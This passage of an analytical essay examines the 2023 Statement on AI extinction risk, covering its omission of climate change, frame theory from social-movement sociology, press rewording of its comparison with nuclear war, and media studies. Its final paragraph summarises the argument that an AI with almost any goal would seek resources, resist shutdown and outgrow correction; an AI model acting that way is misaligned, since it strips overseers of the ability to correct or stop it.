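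Research centres made the grouping more permanent. In 2012 the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Its staff held workshops on nuclear security and climate change, advised on the treaty that bans biological weapons, and worked with others on a report about malicious uses of AI. Krueger was teaching at Cambridge when he proposed the Statement, so he had colleagues who were used to this combination of subjects.

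In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord brought the list to a wider public with his book *The Precipice*, which covers nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI, and gives rough odds for each. Ord was cautious about AI, the newest risk on the list. In the podcast *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, the interviewer reminded him that he had called the case for existential risk from AI "clearly speculative".

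By 2023, specialists had been listing AI, pandemics and nuclear war together for about two decades. They were a small group who read and often worked with one another, so the similarity of their lists is weak evidence that the dangers are alike. But the lists help explain the choice of examples. Someone from this field who needed two well-known dangers to put beside AI would quickly think of nuclear war and pandemics, though climate change would have come to mind as well.

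### The absence of climate change

In the press release, on the signing page and in its newsletter a week later, CAIS gave no reason for leaving out climate change. The best-developed explanations come from readers of the launch announcement on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. These readers, many of whom were pleased with the Statement, were guessing at its authors' reasons or offering their own.

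Several thought that naming climate change would have driven people away. One feared attacks from both sides of American politics. Some on the left would take the comparison as proof that the signatories didn't care enough about climate change, and some on the right would conclude that the risk from AI was just as political or fake. Another thought that many potential signatories would refuse to rank AI with climate change at all. This fits what Hendrycks said about keeping the text short, since an extra example can lose signatures just as an extra demand can. But the connection is only an inference, because he was talking about proposed policies, not examples.

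Other readers replied that leaving out climate change also sent a political signal. Some people on the left already suspected that those who feared extinction from AI were drawing attention away from climate change, and the omission might confirm their suspicion. One reader suggested a broader wording, "risks to our species or our civilization", followed by pandemics, nuclear war and climate change as examples. Another said nobody knew whether mentioning climate change or omitting it would have the larger effect, although surveys or focus groups could have tested this cheaply.

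A second explanation was that AI is closer to nuclear and biological dangers than to climate change in the kind of harm it could cause. One reader argued that these dangers involve far fewer actors, are less a part of daily life and can turn into disasters abruptly. Climate change is gradual and involves nearly everyone, because billions of people burn fuel to heat their homes or get to work. The argument has some merit, since only a few companies could train the largest models in 2023, which is why OpenAI could imagine an agency inspecting them.

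But the organisers often describe the danger in ways that sound more like climate change. Krueger fears competition that pushes companies and states to hand decisions to AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9*, its first after the Statement, explained such competition by comparing AI with climate change, traffic jams and overfishing. In each case everyone would gain from restraint, but each participant gains more by carrying on. The organisers were therefore willing to compare AI with climate change when they had more room than the Statement's 22 words. The difference between gradual and abrupt harm is unlikely to be the whole reason the Statement left climate change out.

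The word "extinction" does not by itself explain why the Statement leaves out climate change. The reader who suggested the broader wording called the omission probably the Statement's biggest problem, while accepting that climate change is unlikely to cause extinction. Most pandemics are also unlikely to cause extinction, yet the Statement names them. Another reader pointed out that the Statement's phrase "societal-scale risks" is broad enough to include climate change.

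The most awkward objection was to the Statement's own examples, pandemics and nuclear war. The reader who raised it thought both were badly short of money and attention, and that climate change was the one major risk the world was handling fairly well. If so, a promise to treat AI the same way would be little comfort. Schneier had signed partly because he thought matching the effort on pandemics was such a low bar. The objection counts against Hendrycks's request for "the same level of effort" as on nuclear risk. It counts less against the Statement, which can also mean that all three dangers should be priorities, however governments treat them now.

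Someone then proposed the protection of the ozone layer as a better example of success. The first reader answered that this had been too easy. Substitutes for the harmful chemicals were already available, and governments had to regulate only a couple of hundred factories in a few countries. Citing it would have suggested that AI was an easy problem too.

Climate campaigners and scientists signed the Statement even though it leaves out climate change. McKibben had published *The End of Nature*, his book on global warming, in 1989, and O'Brien noted that McKibben had also written about the dangers of AI some two decades before the Statement. The Center for AI Safety also lists Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, among the signatories. Robock is known for studying how smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war would cool the planet and ruin harvests.

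## What is frame bridging, and does the Statement fit the concept?

In the sociology of social movements, frame bridging means linking two ways of seeing a problem that are compatible but not yet connected. The Statement looks like an example, because it sets AI risk, which many people still laughed at, beside pandemics and nuclear war, which governments had worried about for decades. Whether the term fits depends on whom CAIS was trying to reach and whether those people already thought of the three dangers together.

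### Frames, from Goffman to social movements

The idea of a frame comes mainly from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who in a 1974 book described frames as "schemata of interpretation", the mental patterns people use to recognise and label what happens around them. Someone running down a street might be late for a train, out for exercise or escaping from a shop. How an onlooker interprets the running determines whether they step aside, wave or call the police.

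*Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) reviews how sociologists applied this idea to activists. Activists simplify events to win supporters, gain the sympathy of bystanders and discourage opponents, and Benford and Snow call the results collective action frames. They add that such a frame is more than a sum of individual attitudes, because people in a movement negotiate its meaning among themselves. The Statement fits this part of the description badly, because a few organisers settled the words and the signatories then brought their own meanings to them.

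Work on frame bridging began with *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation* (Snow, Rochford and colleagues, 1986), which examined how people come to take part in a movement. One school of sociologists had focused on psychology, and another on resources such as money, staff and organisation. Snow and colleagues tried to connect the two approaches, using fieldwork on two religious movements, the peace movement and several neighbourhood movements.

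Their answer was frame alignment. Snow and Benford (2000), in the journal Mobilization, quote the original definition, which describes a link between a person's outlook and an organisation's, such that "some set of" the person's interests, values and beliefs fits the organisation's activities, goals and ideology. The 1986 paper treats some kind of alignment as necessary for taking part.

The open letters of 2023 cast some doubt on that strong claim. Vardi disagreed with almost every line of the Pause letter but signed it anyway. A defender of the theory could reply that the definition requires only a partial fit, and Vardi did believe that AI was too important to leave to the market. But if so small an overlap is enough, almost any signature counts as alignment, and it is hard to see what could refute the claim.

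### The four processes

Snow and colleagues identified four ways in which an organisation can bring its frame into line with other people's: bridging, amplification, extension and transformation.

Benford and Snow define frame bridging as linking "ideologically congruent but structurally unconnected frames" about a particular problem. "Structurally unconnected" means roughly that no organisation or campaign yet joins the people who hold these frames. An organisation can form this link with another movement or with unmobilised people who already share its view, whom sociologists call a sentiment pool.

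A West German campaign against the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund in the late 1980s shows bridging between movements. In *Mesomobilization Contexts*, Gerhards and Rucht studied leaflets from this campaign and one other, and found in each a broad "master frame", built on the idea of imperialism or of hegemonic power, under which many groups could place their own concerns. According to Benford and Snow, the World Bank campaign used this kind of frame to link with peace, ecology, women's, neighbourhood and labour groups.

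Frame amplification means clarifying or strengthening a value or belief that people already hold. Benford and Snow say it matters especially to stigmatized movements. They cite a study by Mitch Berbrier of white separatists in the United States, who tried to shed the stigma of white supremacy by talking about "love", "pride" and "heritage preservation".

In frame extension, an organisation presents its cause as including concerns beyond its main interest that matter to people it hopes to recruit. The American Federation of Labor did this between 1881 and 1955, partly under pressure from market and political forces. Extension is risky, and Benford and Snow report that it has caused disputes within movements over ideological purity and whose territory an issue is. In the American labour movement of 1866–1886, ordinary members extended the frame themselves, in ways their leaders disliked.

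Frame transformation replaces an old understanding with a new one. For example, a campaign might persuade people who had always seen drunk-driving deaths as bad luck to see them as crimes. This concept is the least likely to fit the Statement, since 22 words with no argument can hardly change anyone's basic understanding of AI.

### Two frames and the gap between them

The Statement counts as frame bridging only if it connects two frames. In what could be called the extinction frame, advanced AI is a technology that might kill everyone. In the older catastrophe frame, pandemics and nuclear war are worldwide dangers that governments should prepare for with scientific advice and through international bodies.

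The two frames are compatible in most practical respects. Both support acting early and present the danger as too big for one country to handle alone. They differ on how bad the worst case is. Schneier shows that a person can accept the catastrophe frame for AI while rejecting the extinction frame.

People who work against nuclear war also do not share a single frame. Benford studied the American disarmament movement of the 1980s and found peace groups bitterly divided over whether to blame a general decline in morality, runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism, the United States, the Soviet Union or an outdated system of rival states. An activist who blamed runaway technology could easily add AI to the list of dangers. One who blamed the defence industry or capitalism might be less willing to sign alongside the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Statement names no culprit,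 so both could sign it, but their frames would not be equally compatible with CAIS's.

The condition that the frames be unconnected is harder to meet. Specialists in existential risk had long discussed the three dangers together, so for them the frames were already connected. The frames were probably much less connected for people who worked on only one of the older dangers. Macfarlane, the former nuclear regulator, and Luby, the professor of infectious diseases, are therefore the kind of signatories that bridging should attract. But they signed as individuals, and their signatures don't show that nuclear regulators or epidemiologists in general had begun to connect AI with the dangers they worked on.

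The evidence of bridging to individuals is better. The AI researchers who had worried in private come close to the textbook description of a sentiment pool, and CAIS brought some of them together on one public list.

But that kind of bridging didn't require mentioning pandemics or nuclear war. CAIS could have asked the same researchers to sign a sentence saying only that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. The best evidence for frame bridging is therefore how CAIS collected signatures, and the comparison may have served a different purpose.

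### Other ways to classify the Statement

The Statement could instead be a case of frame extension, in which CAIS reached out to nuclear and pandemic experts by taking in their concerns. It could also be frame amplification, in which the Statement voiced a concern that signatories already held. Or CAIS may simply have borrowed the legitimacy of two accepted dangers without forming any link with the organisations that work on them. The table lists the evidence that would favour each reading.

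| Reading | What CAIS would have been doing | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Bridging between movements | Connecting AI safety with disarmament or public health groups | Joint campaigns, shared funds or staff, AI appearing in those groups' own material after May 2023 |
| Bridging to individuals | Finding people who already agreed but had no organisation | Signatories who shared the view before CAIS contacted them and had never campaigned on it |
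| Extension | Taking on nuclear and pandemic risk as causes of its own | New CAIS work on those dangers, internal disputes about its mission |
| Amplification | Strengthening and voicing beliefs that people already held | Earlier statements by the same signatories |
| Borrowed legitimacy | Using the seriousness of familiar dangers to make AI seem serious | Readers who take AI risk more seriously when they see it beside nuclear war |

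The West German campaigns show that bridging between movements can involve much more than the Statement did. Gerhards and Rucht describe coordinating bodies that prepared the protests, collected resources for them, and supplied an interpretation that the member groups could share. CAIS asked individuals for their signatures. Its press release called the signatories a coalition, but the Statement didn't commit a disarmament group or a health agency to any work on AI, or commit CAIS to any work for them.

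Frame extension also looks like a weak fit. The Statement takes for granted that pandemics and nuclear war are priorities and contains no request for more work on either. Extension tends to cause disputes over whether an organization has drifted from its mission. Readers on the effective altruism forum argued about the omission of climate change, but they disagreed over which example would win more support and did not accuse CAIS of such drift.

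Amplification best describes the signatories whose earlier views are on record. Yudkowsky, Altman and McKibben had all written publicly about the dangers of AI before the Statement appeared, so none of them needed CAIS to make the connection. The record is thinner for the less famous signatories, and public documents can't settle the matter because they don't show worries that people kept private. Interviews like those Struckman and Kupiec held about the Pause letter would help, especially if they included people from nuclear and health work and asked what each had thought about AI before CAIS wrote to them.

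The borrowed legitimacy explanation could be true alongside any of the others, because it concerns the Statement's effect on readers, not how the signatories came to sign. Borrowing legitimacy also seems the most likely function of the comparison. A legislator who had never heard of extinction from AI already knew that nuclear war was serious, and so could understand how serious AI risk was said to be without reading an argument.

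### A problem without a culprit or a remedy

Benford and Snow divide framing into three tasks. Diagnostic framing identifies a problem and who or what is to blame for it. Prognostic framing proposes a solution, or at least a plan of attack. Motivational framing gives people a reason to act.

The Statement performs half of the diagnostic task. It identifies a problem, extinction, and attributes it to "AI", without blaming any company, government or pressure to compete. That probably made it less compelling to people who go to demonstrations. *What strikes the responsive chord* (Ketelaars, 2016) compared how well different frames matched the views of protest participants. The match was closer when a frame held a specific person or organisation responsible than when it blamed a general actor or an intangible cause. By that standard, "AI" is a poor target for blame. But CAIS wanted signatures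 from the laboratories, and Altman would presumably not have signed a sentence blaming OpenAI.

The Statement contains no prognosis, or proposed solution, unless making something "a global priority" counts as one. According to Benford and Snow, proposed solutions are one of the main things that separate organisations within the same movement, which suggests why leaving them out helped. They cite the American campaign against the death penalty, which split into abolitionists, who wanted to end it, and litigators, who tried to save their clients one at a time. Altman and Yudkowsky disagreed about remedies at least as much as these two groups did.

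Benford and Snow note that opponents' attacks often force activists to spell out their solutions more clearly than they otherwise would. They also report that the diagnosis of a problem tends to limit which solutions seem reasonable. The Statement's diagnosis is so general that it rules out almost no solutions, and a signatory could support a ban, licensing or research grants.

For the motivational task, Benford found that American disarmament activists gave four kinds of reason to act: severity (how bad the danger is), urgency (how soon people must act), efficacy (the belief that action can work) and propriety (the sense that acting is a duty). But when activists stressed how severe and urgent the nuclear threat was, they became less confident that they could do anything about it. They kept going by developing stronger language about duty.

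Anyone who warns about extinction from AI faces the same problem, since a danger that large can make effort seem pointless. The Statement expresses severity through "extinction" and duty through "should". It proposes no remedy, so it can't directly convey efficacy, the belief that action can work, but the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war gives readers some sense of it. Institutions already exist to reduce both dangers, and neither has wiped out humanity. Hendrycks drew on this when he cited the world's cooperation on nuclear risk as a model.

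Sociologists distinguish between getting people to agree and getting them to act. Benford and Snow describe the second as moving people "from the balcony to the barricades". The Statement was almost entirely an attempt to get agreement. Its signatories had nothing further to do once CAIS had confirmed their names.

### The conditions for resonance

A frame resonates when its intended audience finds it convincing and relevant. Benford and Snow attribute resonance to the frame's credibility and its salience, or importance, to that audience.

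Credibility depends partly on who is speaking, and the Statement was exceptionally strong in this respect. Disarmament groups in the 1980s used former insiders such as Admiral Eugene Carroll and Daniel Ellsberg as speakers, because people who had worked in defence were harder to dismiss. Hinton, who had just left Google, was a similar kind of speaker. The chief executives who signed knew the technology well, which gave the warning weight, but readers had reason to wonder about their motives because they still ran the companies whose products they were warning about.

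A further condition is consistency between what people claim and what they do. Benford and Snow attribute part of the Chinese student movement's rapid growth in 1989 to the match between the students' words and their conduct at Tiananmen Square, which contrasted with the government's record. Executives who sign a warning about extinction and then keep training larger models lack this consistency, a problem that academics who sign it don't have.

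A credible frame also needs events that its audience can read as evidence. By May 2023, the rapid improvement from ChatGPT to GPT-4 had made it easier to believe that AI might soon become far more capable, but there was no known case of an AI system killing on a large scale. The comparison partly filled this gap with real disasters of another kind, which show that worldwide catastrophes happen but not that AI could cause one. Benford and Snow stress that a claim can resonate without being true, as long as some audience can take the events as signs of it, so a resonant comparison can still be a bad one.

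A frame's salience depends on how central its values are to people's lives and how well it fits their everyday experience and the stories of their culture. Survival is about as central as a value can be. The Statement's weak point is experience, because nobody has lived through anything like extinction. Ketelaars found that frames close to people's everyday lives matched protesters' views better than abstract, technical or distant ones. COVID-19 helped here, because almost every reader in 2023 had lived through a pandemic.

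But people drew different lessons from the pandemic, and experience can also turn people against a frame. Benford and Snow cite Alena Heitlinger's research on Czech women, many of whom rejected the goal of equality after 1989. The communist state had pushed them into paid work while they still carried the burden at home, so they associated equality with exhaustion. Someone who came out of COVID-19 believing that experts had exaggerated the threat might likewise trust the Statement less because it mentions pandemics. Culture also had mixed effects, since stories about machines that turn on their makers made the warning easy to understand but also easy to dismiss as science fiction.

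### The charge of circularity

One objection is that explaining a campaign's success by resonance can be circular. A researcher sees that a campaign succeeded, finds features that might have resonated, and concludes that resonance caused the success. For the Statement, the argument would be that its wording must have resonated because so many prominent people signed, and that they signed because it resonated.

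Which of the two 2023 texts resonated more depends on the measure. The Pause letter did far better in total signatures, while the Statement did better in signatures from the leading laboratories. An analyst could pick either measure and then find qualities in the winning text to explain the result, so such reasoning establishes little.

Benford (1997) criticized the field he had helped to found for its lack of "systematic empirical studies", and argued that it could not blame its youth because more than two decades had passed since Goffman's book. The review he wrote with Snow three years later still introduces most of the conditions for resonance with the word "hypothetically". It says that little research had examined consistency and that no study had directly tested how much centrality matters. It also describes Heitlinger's work as one of the few studies of a framing attempt that failed.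 The shortage of such studies is a serious gap, because a feature can't explain success if failed campaigns had it just as often.

A frame can also succeed for reasons other than resonance. Steve Valocchi, who studied the American civil rights movement, concluded that its "rights frame" won out over rival frames because of who controlled funding, which organisations political leaders favoured and which ones the authorities repressed. A similar account of the Statement would give more weight to CAIS's contacts, Hinton's early signature and his departure from Google in the same month than to the wording.

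The best reply to the charge of circularity is that researchers can measure resonance separately from success. Ketelaars did part of this by comparing frames with the views of individual protesters, instead of judging the frames by the size of the protests. But everyone at a protest was willing to turn up, so a full test also needs people who stayed at home or, for an open letter, people who declined to sign.

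CAIS could have run a fairly simple test of this kind before launching the Statement, by dividing a few hundred AI researchers at random into three groups. One group would have seen the sentence as published, another the sentence without the comparison, and the third the sentence with climate change added. Each person would have rated how closely the sentence matched their own view, and some time later CAIS would have asked them to sign. If the ratings predicted who signed, resonance would help explain the signatures. If all three versions drew the same share of signatures, then mentioning pandemics and nuclear war did little to win over researchers, though it may have influenced the journalists and politicians who read the sentence afterwards.

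## How did the press report the comparison?

News reports of the Statement usually quoted its 22 words in full, but their headlines and opening lines often replaced "alongside" with "on par with". Many readers would have taken the new wording to mean that AI was as likely as nuclear war to cause a catastrophe, or would be as destructive, though the signatories had agreed to neither claim.

### From "alongside" to "on par"

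The Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, was the first to strengthen the comparison. It put "on Scale with Nuclear War" in the heading of its press release and left out pandemics. Further down, Hendrycks asked for equal effort, which is a claim about priority rather than scale, so reporters could take either version from the same page.

In the New York Times, Roose wrote in his opening line that AI "should be considered a societal risk on a par with pandemics and nuclear wars". He kept the word "should", so the line still works as a recommendation. An earlier version survives in *AI Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, an extract on the technology news site Slashdot. That version described the industry leaders as still "planning to warn" and already included the phrase "on par". The Times therefore didn't copy the phrase from other outlets' coverage of the release,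 though Roose may have taken it from CAIS.

Headline writers strongly influenced how the press presented the comparison, as one Washington Post story shows. The Spokesman-Review, an American regional newspaper, ran it as *AI poses 'risk of extinction' on par with nukes, tech leaders say* (2023). The story opened with a warning of "an existential threat to humanity" and made no claim of parity. A New Zealand paper ran the same text under the headline *'Risk of extinction' with AI, tech leaders claim*, which left out nuclear weapons and used the more doubtful "claim" instead of "say".

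Engadget gave both readings. Its headline was *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war*, and the line under it called reducing the risk a "global priority". Other outlets began with extinction, without the comparison. O'Brien's Associated Press article opened with a warning from scientists and industry leaders about "the perils that artificial intelligence poses to humankind". Apart from quoting the statement, BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* did not mention the comparison with nuclear war until well into the article.

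The strangest version was the Washington Examiner's *Industry leaders warn of extinction risk posed by artificial intelligence* (2023). According to its opening line, the signatories wanted to stop the threat of "extinction" via nuclear war. This presented nuclear war as the way AI would kill people, rather than as a risk to compare with AI.

### Three meanings of "on par"

The Statement calls for making AI risk a priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, which means only that these dangers deserve similar attention. They could deserve it without being equally likely or equally harmful.

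Suppose one danger has a 1% chance of killing 10 million people this decade, and another has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing all 8 billion. Multiplying probability by deaths gives 100,000 expected deaths for the first and 80,000 for the second. A government that set its priorities by expected deaths would give them similar attention, even though the first is 1,000 times as likely and the second is 800 times as deadly.

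Some outlets reported the comparison as one of priority. Vincent's headline for Australia's ABC, which described AI as a global priority "like pandemics and nuclear war", was the closest to the original statement. LBC's *Artificial intelligence warning over human extinction* (2023), an explainer from the PA news agency, reported that experts wanted the risks treated with the same urgency as nuclear war.

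Other outlets compared the dangers themselves. In Fortune, Bove's (2023) *Sam Altman and other technologists warn that A.I. poses a 'risk of extinction'* described threats to human survival on par with nuclear warfare and pandemics. AppleInsider's *AI could lead humanity to extinction if not controlled, claims experts* described AI as becoming "as dangerous" as both. *AI poses risk of extinction, tech leaders warn in open letter* made the clearest claim of equal probability, giving AI "as high a risk of killing off humankind" as nuclear war and "COVID-like pandemics" in its opening line. Taken literally, that is a weak warning, because COVID-19 came nowhere near causing human extinction.

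The table gives ten examples chosen to show the range of wording, so the number of rows for each reading doesn't indicate how common that reading was.

| Source | Who was warning | Wording of the comparison | Most natural reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, heading | "Top AI Scientists" | "on Scale with Nuclear War" | Severity or probability |
| Roose, opening | "industry leaders" | "should be considered a societal risk on a par with" both | Priority |
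| The Spokesman-Review, headline | "tech leaders" | "on par with nukes" | Severity or probability |
| Engadget, headline | "industry leaders" | "on par with nuclear war" | Severity or probability |
| Bove, opening | "Technologists and computer science experts" | "on par with nuclear warfare and global pandemics" | Severity or probability |
| Vincent, headline | "Tech world" | "should be a global priority like pandemics and nuclear war" | Priority |
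| LBC, opening | "dozens of experts" | "the same urgency as nuclear war" | Priority |
| AppleInsider, opening | "Experts" | "as dangerous as pandemics and nuclear war" | Severity |
| *AI poses risk of extinction, tech leaders warn in open letter*, opening | Scientists, executives and public figures | "as high a risk of killing off humankind" | Probability |
| BBC, opening | "experts" | None | Extinction only |

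Four of these versions mention nuclear war but not pandemics, so their readers miss a reason to take the comparison loosely. Pandemics recur, while a nuclear war between major powers has never happened, so extinction from AI can't be exactly as likely as both.

Critics soon began arguing with the press's wording. The day after the release, Salon published *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023), although the Statement had not claimed that it was. One critic in the article, the retired nuclear scientist Cheryl Rofer, rejected the idea that AI poses any risk of human extinction, so she would have objected even if the press had kept the Statement's word "alongside."

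### Executives, scientists and missing details

CAIS had attributed the warning to scientists, but many editors attributed it to executives. DW's headline referred to "Top AI executives", though DW also reported that academics and businesspeople made up most of the list. Al Jazeera's headline was *AI poses 'risk of extinction', tech CEOs warn* (Hale, 2023). In the United States, ABC News's *AI leaders warn the technology poses 'risk of extinction'* (Zahn, 2023) began with "business leaders and public figures". Insurance Journal, a trade magazine, mentioned experts as well as executives in its headline, *Top AI CEOs, Experts Raise 'Risk of Extinction' From AI* (2023).

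Altman's name was an obvious choice for a headline, since he had testified in the Senate two weeks earlier. But the emphasis misled readers about the list of signatories, whose largest group was university staff. It also encouraged them to judge the warning by the motives of a few executives, although most signatories did not run companies.

The executives made the story more interesting because they were warning about their own product. Roose described their position as "unusual", since many of them were racing to build the technology faster than their competitors. PC Gamer satirized it in *AI industry begs someone to please stop the AI industry*. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Goudarzi asked why anyone would release and keep improving something they feared so much. She wrote that AI is not a natural disaster like a tsunami, over which people have little control.

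The Spokesman-Review included Altman's earlier argument to Congress that releasing AI early lets society understand and evaluate its risks before the technology becomes too powerful to control. That is a reason to release today's systems, but less clearly a reason to race towards much stronger ones.

Reporters disagreed about whether the Statement was clear. The Daily Beast's *AI Industry Leaders Issue Stark Warning on 'Risk of Extinction'* said the warning "could not be much clearer", while DW used the subheading "Details scant". Both descriptions are fair, because the Statement gives a clear conclusion but does not explain how AI might cause extinction.

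The Statement doesn't explain how AI could cause extinction, so some journalists added an explanation. The BBC took four scenarios from CAIS's website: AI used to build weapons, misinformation that destabilises society, power concentrated in fewer hands, and people growing dependent on machines, as in the film *Wall-E*. The Washington Post's account, as The Spokesman-Review printed it, described a doomsday in which the technology "grows sentient" and tries to destroy humans. The Statement doesn't mention sentience, and an AI system could be dangerous without it.

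Other reports added a call for limits on AI that is not in the Statement. MPR News' *Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI* (2023), for example, opened by saying that experts were warning it was "time to impose limits" on AI.

### How quickly the doubts appeared

Sceptical coverage began on the day of the release. The BBC reported within its first four paragraphs that others thought the fears were "overblown". *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023), published the same day in the Los Angeles Times, raises the question of whether the warning is a marketing ploy. The question also appears at the end of the article's web address, but not in the headline on the page. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz pointed out that CAIS's funding was opaque and speculated about a link with executives' calls for regulation.

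Much of this criticism was older than the Statement. After two months of argument over the Pause letter, journalists knew which critics to call and often already had quotes from them. The Los Angeles Times quoted its columnist Brian Merchant, who had written in March that doomsday talk suited Altman's marketing. The BBC reused an earlier comment from Narayanan. The week before the Statement, the Washington Post had interviewed Tim Wu, a former White House adviser who doubted that AI was like nuclear technology.

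Fast Company focused more on what such letters achieve. It wrote that it remained to be seen whether this one would change the pace of work at companies such as OpenAI and Google, and reported that some people doubted the signatories' good faith. Yudkowsky told the magazine that the statement was broad enough to include him, since it sounds true both to people who think the problem is more or less under control and to people who expect AI to kill everyone by default.

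Popular Science also expressed doubt in its headline, *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype*. At CNN, Darcy (2023) had the opposite concern. He began his headline with *Experts are warning AI could lead to human extinction* and then asked whether people were taking the warning seriously enough.

### A view from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists

The Bulletin is unusually well placed to judge a comparison with nuclear war. Veterans of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, founded it in 1945, and it sets the Doomsday Clock, an annual assessment of how close humanity is to destroying itself. Its editor in chief, John Mecklin, discussed the Statement by email with Mike Laws, and Columbia Journalism Review published the exchange on 7 June as *Q&A* (2023).

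Mecklin thought the warnings would be useful if they led governments to take the dangers seriously and begin working out how to manage AI technologies. He did not say that the danger was equal to that of nuclear war. He said experts differ significantly over whether, and how soon, machine superintelligence might exist, and that the board that sets the Clock had discussed those differences.

Laws asked whether AI developers who warn about AI are so different from the Bulletin's founders. Mecklin did not address the parallel, but replied that Goudarzi had only reported some observers' doubts and that the Bulletin publishes conflicting views. The Columbia Journalism Review quoted a description of the founders as "conscience-stricken alumni" of the bomb project, so the parallel seems to fit Hinton, who had left Google, better than Altman.

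In 2020 the Bulletin's Mecklin had also described disruptive technologies, the category that includes AI, as a "threat multiplier" for nuclear weapons and climate change. In the 2023 interview he confirmed that the board discusses automation in weapons and in the systems that command them. On this view, AI can matter a great deal by making nuclear war more likely, even if it never threatens humanity by itself. Headlines that present AI and nuclear war as separate dangers leave out this possibility.

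Some people at the Bulletin went further than Mecklin. He pointed Laws to a Newsweek article from May, co-written by the Bulletin's chief executive and headlined "AI Is the Nuclear Bomb of the 21st Century". The article appeared before the Statement, and its headline made a bolder comparison than most of those that followed.

### How much of the coverage was about extinction?

Several researchers have measured news coverage of AI risks, but none of the large studies separates out reports of the Statement, so they can't show how often the press changed the Statement's "alongside" to "on par".

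The study closest in time to the statement is *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, by Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024). They collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, covering the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch. They used software to label the type of situation described in each sentence that mentioned AI, such as a warning with a speaker and a topic. Linguists call these types frames, using the term more narrowly than sociologists do.

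The share of labels that were warnings roughly tripled after the launch. The proportion of articles with language of danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Two annotators read 400 sentences containing such language, half from each period. Mentions of broad or unspecified threats from AI roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% of sentences by one annotator's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's.

Ryazanov and colleagues stopped collecting data on 31 May 2023, the day after the release, so nearly all of this change came before the Statement. When CAIS released it, warnings were already much more common in the news than before, and were often vague. That may have made the Statement easier to report.

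In Spain, García-Orosa, González-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in the public debate*, gathered 2,705 texts about AI that six news outlets published between December 2022 and November 2023. They found 547 statements that used the word "risk" and specified who or what was in danger. The largest group, 152 statements (about 28%), concerned civilisation and humanity. Another 145 concerned individuals, and the smallest group, with five, concerned the environment.

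Their search may have favoured warnings like the Statement, because it would catch every mention of a "risk of extinction" but miss a "threat to humanity". The class also includes severe damage to civilisation, not only extinction. The outlets published 316 AI texts in May 2023 and 221 in June, so the Statement did not start a lasting rise in their AI coverage.

Extinction was a much smaller subject in coverage from a longer period and more countries. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) studied English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Of 16,312 articles that reported some harm from AI, 7.24% mentioned existential risks, such as human extinction or a catastrophic loss of control, while 50.6% mentioned societal risks, including lost jobs and political deception. Outlets rated as right-biased mentioned existential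 risks somewhat more often than left-biased ones (9.1% compared with 6.8%).

These percentages are approximate. Allaham and colleagues sorted the harms with GPT-4o, an AI model, which put about 15% of 1,060 human-labelled examples in a clearly wrong category. They also could not retrieve most of the articles they wanted, because of paywalls and missing pages. The 7% and the Spanish 28% are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of articles about any harm and the second is a share of statements containing a particular word.

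*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same researchers, covered six countries with a different list of risks and again found social and economic dangers prominent. A study of three newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil, summarised in the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, also found less hype than critics had assumed. *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (Horváthová, 2025), a master's dissertation, is more relevant because it examines British reports of AI as an existential risk, but its close reading of selected articles can't show how common their wording was.

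Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* quotes Nick Diakopoulos, one of the researchers behind the 7% figure, criticising early coverage of ChatGPT as "the Hollywood-ification of the public's understanding of AI". His criticism and the later figure can both be right, since stories about extinction may have been rare over nearly three years but dominated the news for a few days around 30 May 2023.

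## Is the risk from AI comparable to pandemics and nuclear war?

Two dangers can be comparable because they work in similar ways or because they are about the same size. Headlines such as "on par with nuclear war" referred to size, while Hendrycks assumed the dangers work in similar ways when he talked about treaties and arms races. A government would prepare very differently for an asteroid and an engineered disease, even if the two were equally likely to kill everyone.

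### Seven points of comparison

| Property | Pandemics | Nuclear war | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known mechanism | Infection | Blast, fire and radiation, possibly followed by famine | Several proposed, none seen on a large scale |
| Precedent | Many, including COVID-19 | Two bombs in 1945, none in war since | None |
| Capacity to kill everyone | Very doubtful for a natural disease, less so for an engineered one | Doubtful | Unknown |
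| Number of actors | None needed for a natural outbreak, a growing number for an engineered one | Nine states | A few companies at the frontier, but millions of users |
| Controllable materials | Few, since germs reproduce | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Advanced chips, though anyone can copy a released model |
| Civilian benefits | Large, from the same biology | Moderate, mainly electricity and medicine | Large, from the same systems |
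| Ease of verification | Low | Fairly high | Low so far |

The comparison is weakest on how AI would cause a catastrophe. Doctors can watch a virus spread, and physicists can calculate what a warhead does to a city. The proposed routes to an AI disaster, such as Bengio's four, rest mostly on arguments. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reduce the routes in the literature to two: accidents or misuse, and AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human survival.

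The argument about conflicting goals gets more attention and builds on Bengio's points about badly specified goals and harmful subgoals. Almost any goal gives a system a reason to gather resources and to stay switched on, since it can't achieve the goal after being shut down. If the system could also improve itself until it was far more capable than people, they might discover the mistake in its goals too late to correct it. Critics can dispute any of these steps, but not how smallpox causes harm.

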